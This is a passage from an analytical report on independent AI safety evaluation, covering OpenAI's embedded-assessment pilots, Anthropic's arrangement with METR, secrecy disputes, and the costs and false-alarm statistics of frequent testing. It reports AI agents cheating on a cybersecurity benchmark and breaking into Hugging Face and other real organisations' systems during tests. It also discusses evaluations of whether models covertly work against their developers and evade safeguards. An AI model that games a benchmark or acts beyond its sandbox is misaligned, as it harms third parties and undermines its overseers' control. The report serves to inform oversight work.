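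Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can then say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination.

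Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. Faculty's staff may still do good work, but Accenture could lose a client if they write a critical report.

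#### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
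| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will see raw reasoning from a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documentation. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results on internal-only models, but the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

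Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers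 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluation teams and choose which employees they meet. Screening evaluators for security is reasonable, but choosing the employees is harder to defend because those with the most worrying information may be left out.

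A dispute in October made that concern more pressing. OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to them.

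OpenAI said the pilots would focus on alignment and safeguards. None of the four is mainly tasked with deciding whether the next model has crossed a capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity, so OpenAI still needs separate outside tests for that.

### Secrecy, security and duplicated work

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, because details of a training method could help competitors and a description of a weakness could help attackers. But an evaluator may need the same information to judge the risk. For example, Anthropic redacted the causes of its faster progress, which are both a trade secret and evidence about how much faster that progress could become.

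Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having an employee present would make it hard to interview staff in confidence. The ban would protect secrets, but it would further limit the small pool of people who can do this work and make it harder for them to compare companies.

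In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Evaluators can do most of their work on the developer's own computers and premises, so protecting secrets doesn't require limiting what they see. They can also agree to delay publishing a flaw. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, provided it has a fixed limit and doesn't apply to findings that are merely embarrassing.

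Much of what outside evaluators do repeats tests the developer's own staff have already done, and a developer might also object to this. The work takes up the time of engineers who could be improving safeguards. But METR found the miscounted survey answer and the understated acceleration through this kind of repetition. Evaluators can avoid wasted effort by checking the few claims on which the company's conclusion depends. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This leaves out dangers the developer never mentioned, so evaluators also need some time to follow their own leads.

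### When tests reached real systems

Capability tests can cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cyber tests and entered the systems of real organisations. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face incident, including one about an Australian government website.

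OpenAI temporarily halted some of its models' work and also brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They started with two days on site and had six in total.

They had far more material than three people could read in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With a longer visit, the team could have checked more of it. METR is now investigating the incidents at Anthropic as well. It proposes to investigate such incidents using transcripts, interviews with employees and a study of the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

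These incidents change the case for frequent testing, because each run of a hacking test is another chance for something to go wrong. The Heron suite includes 2,000 cyber runs. If one run in 100,000 reached a real system, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 8% with quarterly testing and about 65% with weekly testing. The true rate is unknown and depends on the precautions, but a company that wants to test more often needs better containment to keep the yearly risk the same.

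### The case for testing more often

The most obvious benefit of frequent testing is an earlier warning. If a model is equally likely to cross a danger level at any time between two tests, the company will discover this half an interval late on average. That is three months with two tests a year, and three and a half days with weekly tests. A company that tests frequently can also keep a smaller safety buffer.

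Frequent tests also reveal trends. If each score has an independent error of four points, as Heron's did, a line fitted through 12 monthly scores would estimate the rate of improvement with about a third less error than the first and last scores alone. The company could also see roughly when progress sped up and look for the cause. METR needed such a series to detect the acceleration at Anthropic, and unreleased models were an important part of the series. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

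Regular tests are also less affected by release schedules, and an unwelcome finding is easier to accept when no launch depends on it. METR's pilot in February and March had fixed dates for all four companies, regardless of what they were about to release.

### What frequent testing costs

Each round of the Heron company's suite takes 6,000 runs, which costs $30,000 at an illustrative $5 a run. The table also includes the 10 hours an expert needs to read the flagged cyber transcripts, and an assumed 5% chance of a false alarm in each round.

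| Rounds a year | Cost of runs | Expert reading | Average wait for a warning | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $60,000 | 20 hours | 3 months | 10% |
| 4 | $120,000 | 40 hours | 6.5 weeks | 19% |
| 12 | $360,000 | 120 hours | 2 weeks | 46% |
| 52 | $1.56 million | 520 hours | 3.5 days | 93% |

Each run could easily cost more. If every run used 2.5 million tokens, the limit Dubois and colleagues set, at $5 per million tokens, a round would cost $75,000 and weekly testing would cost $3.9 million a year.

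Even that cost is small for a frontier developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, and weekly testing at $5 a run would use less than 1% of one company's yearly investment. The extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring probably costs much more. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, by contrast relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from developers, although they give it free access and tokens.

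Skilled people are scarcer than computing power. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours of work, assuming 40-hour weeks. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is $110,000, nearly as much as a year of quarterly runs. Building tests can take even more work. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks, at 64 hours per task, would cost $576,000 at the same rate.

#### Using up the questions

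Frequent testing also uses up an outside evaluator's private tasks, because sending a task to a developer's servers reveals it to the developer. Even if the developer promises not to train on the task, the evaluator has to trust that nobody will do so by accident. An evaluator that has 1,200 private tasks and uses 300 new ones each round can test quarterly for a year, but weekly for only four weeks.

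Scores can become misleading inside the company even if the tasks never leak. Developers who see the results every week will naturally keep the training changes that raise or lower them, so after a year the suite may measure how well the company has adapted to it.

An evaluator can reuse tasks in most rounds and save new ones for two rounds a year, to check whether scores on the reused tasks are still reliable.

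#### False alarms over a year

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to every round. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n rounds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With weekly testing, the company should expect 2.6 false alarms a year. If each one led to the full two-week expert assessment, the experts would spend about five weeks a year investigating harmless models. They might also start to assume that new alarms were false, which would be worse than the lost time.

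Successive rounds are not fully independent, because they often use the same tasks on similar checkpoints. A quirk that causes one false alarm may cause another the following week. The company will then have fewer separate false alarms than the formula predicts, but they will come in clusters, and it could mistake a real increase in danger for another false alarm.

Raising the alert threshold is a poor solution. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 10% with weekly tests, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate per round from 5% to about 0.2%. If a test has 100 independent tasks, and a harmless model succeeds on 50% of such tasks and a dangerous one on 60%, the company would have to raise its alert threshold from about 58% to 64%. Its chance of missing the dangerous model in a given round would then rise from 36% to 82%.

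With about 500 tasks, the company could reach the 0.2% rate and miss the dangerous model only 5% of the time. But someone would have to write the extra 400 tasks, and running each one ten times in both setups would add about $40,000 to every round.

When a test is run often, the first response to an alarm should usually take little work. An alarm in a weekly round could lead to temporary restrictions and a day in which someone reads the transcripts. A full expert assessment would follow only if the reader finds no fault that explains the score. The company should record how often alarms prove false and publish the figure. Otherwise its staff could dismiss a real alarm as another false one, and nobody outside the company could tell.

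A developer could run the automated suite every month and invite an outside team twice a year, on dates that don't depend on releases. At the prices above, and if each outside assessment lasted as long as METR's at Anthropic, this would cost about $580,000 a year, roughly a third of the cost of running the suite every week. The developer would still need to test before each release and whenever another trigger fired. The outside team should choose some of the checkpoints itself, including ones the developer never planned to release.
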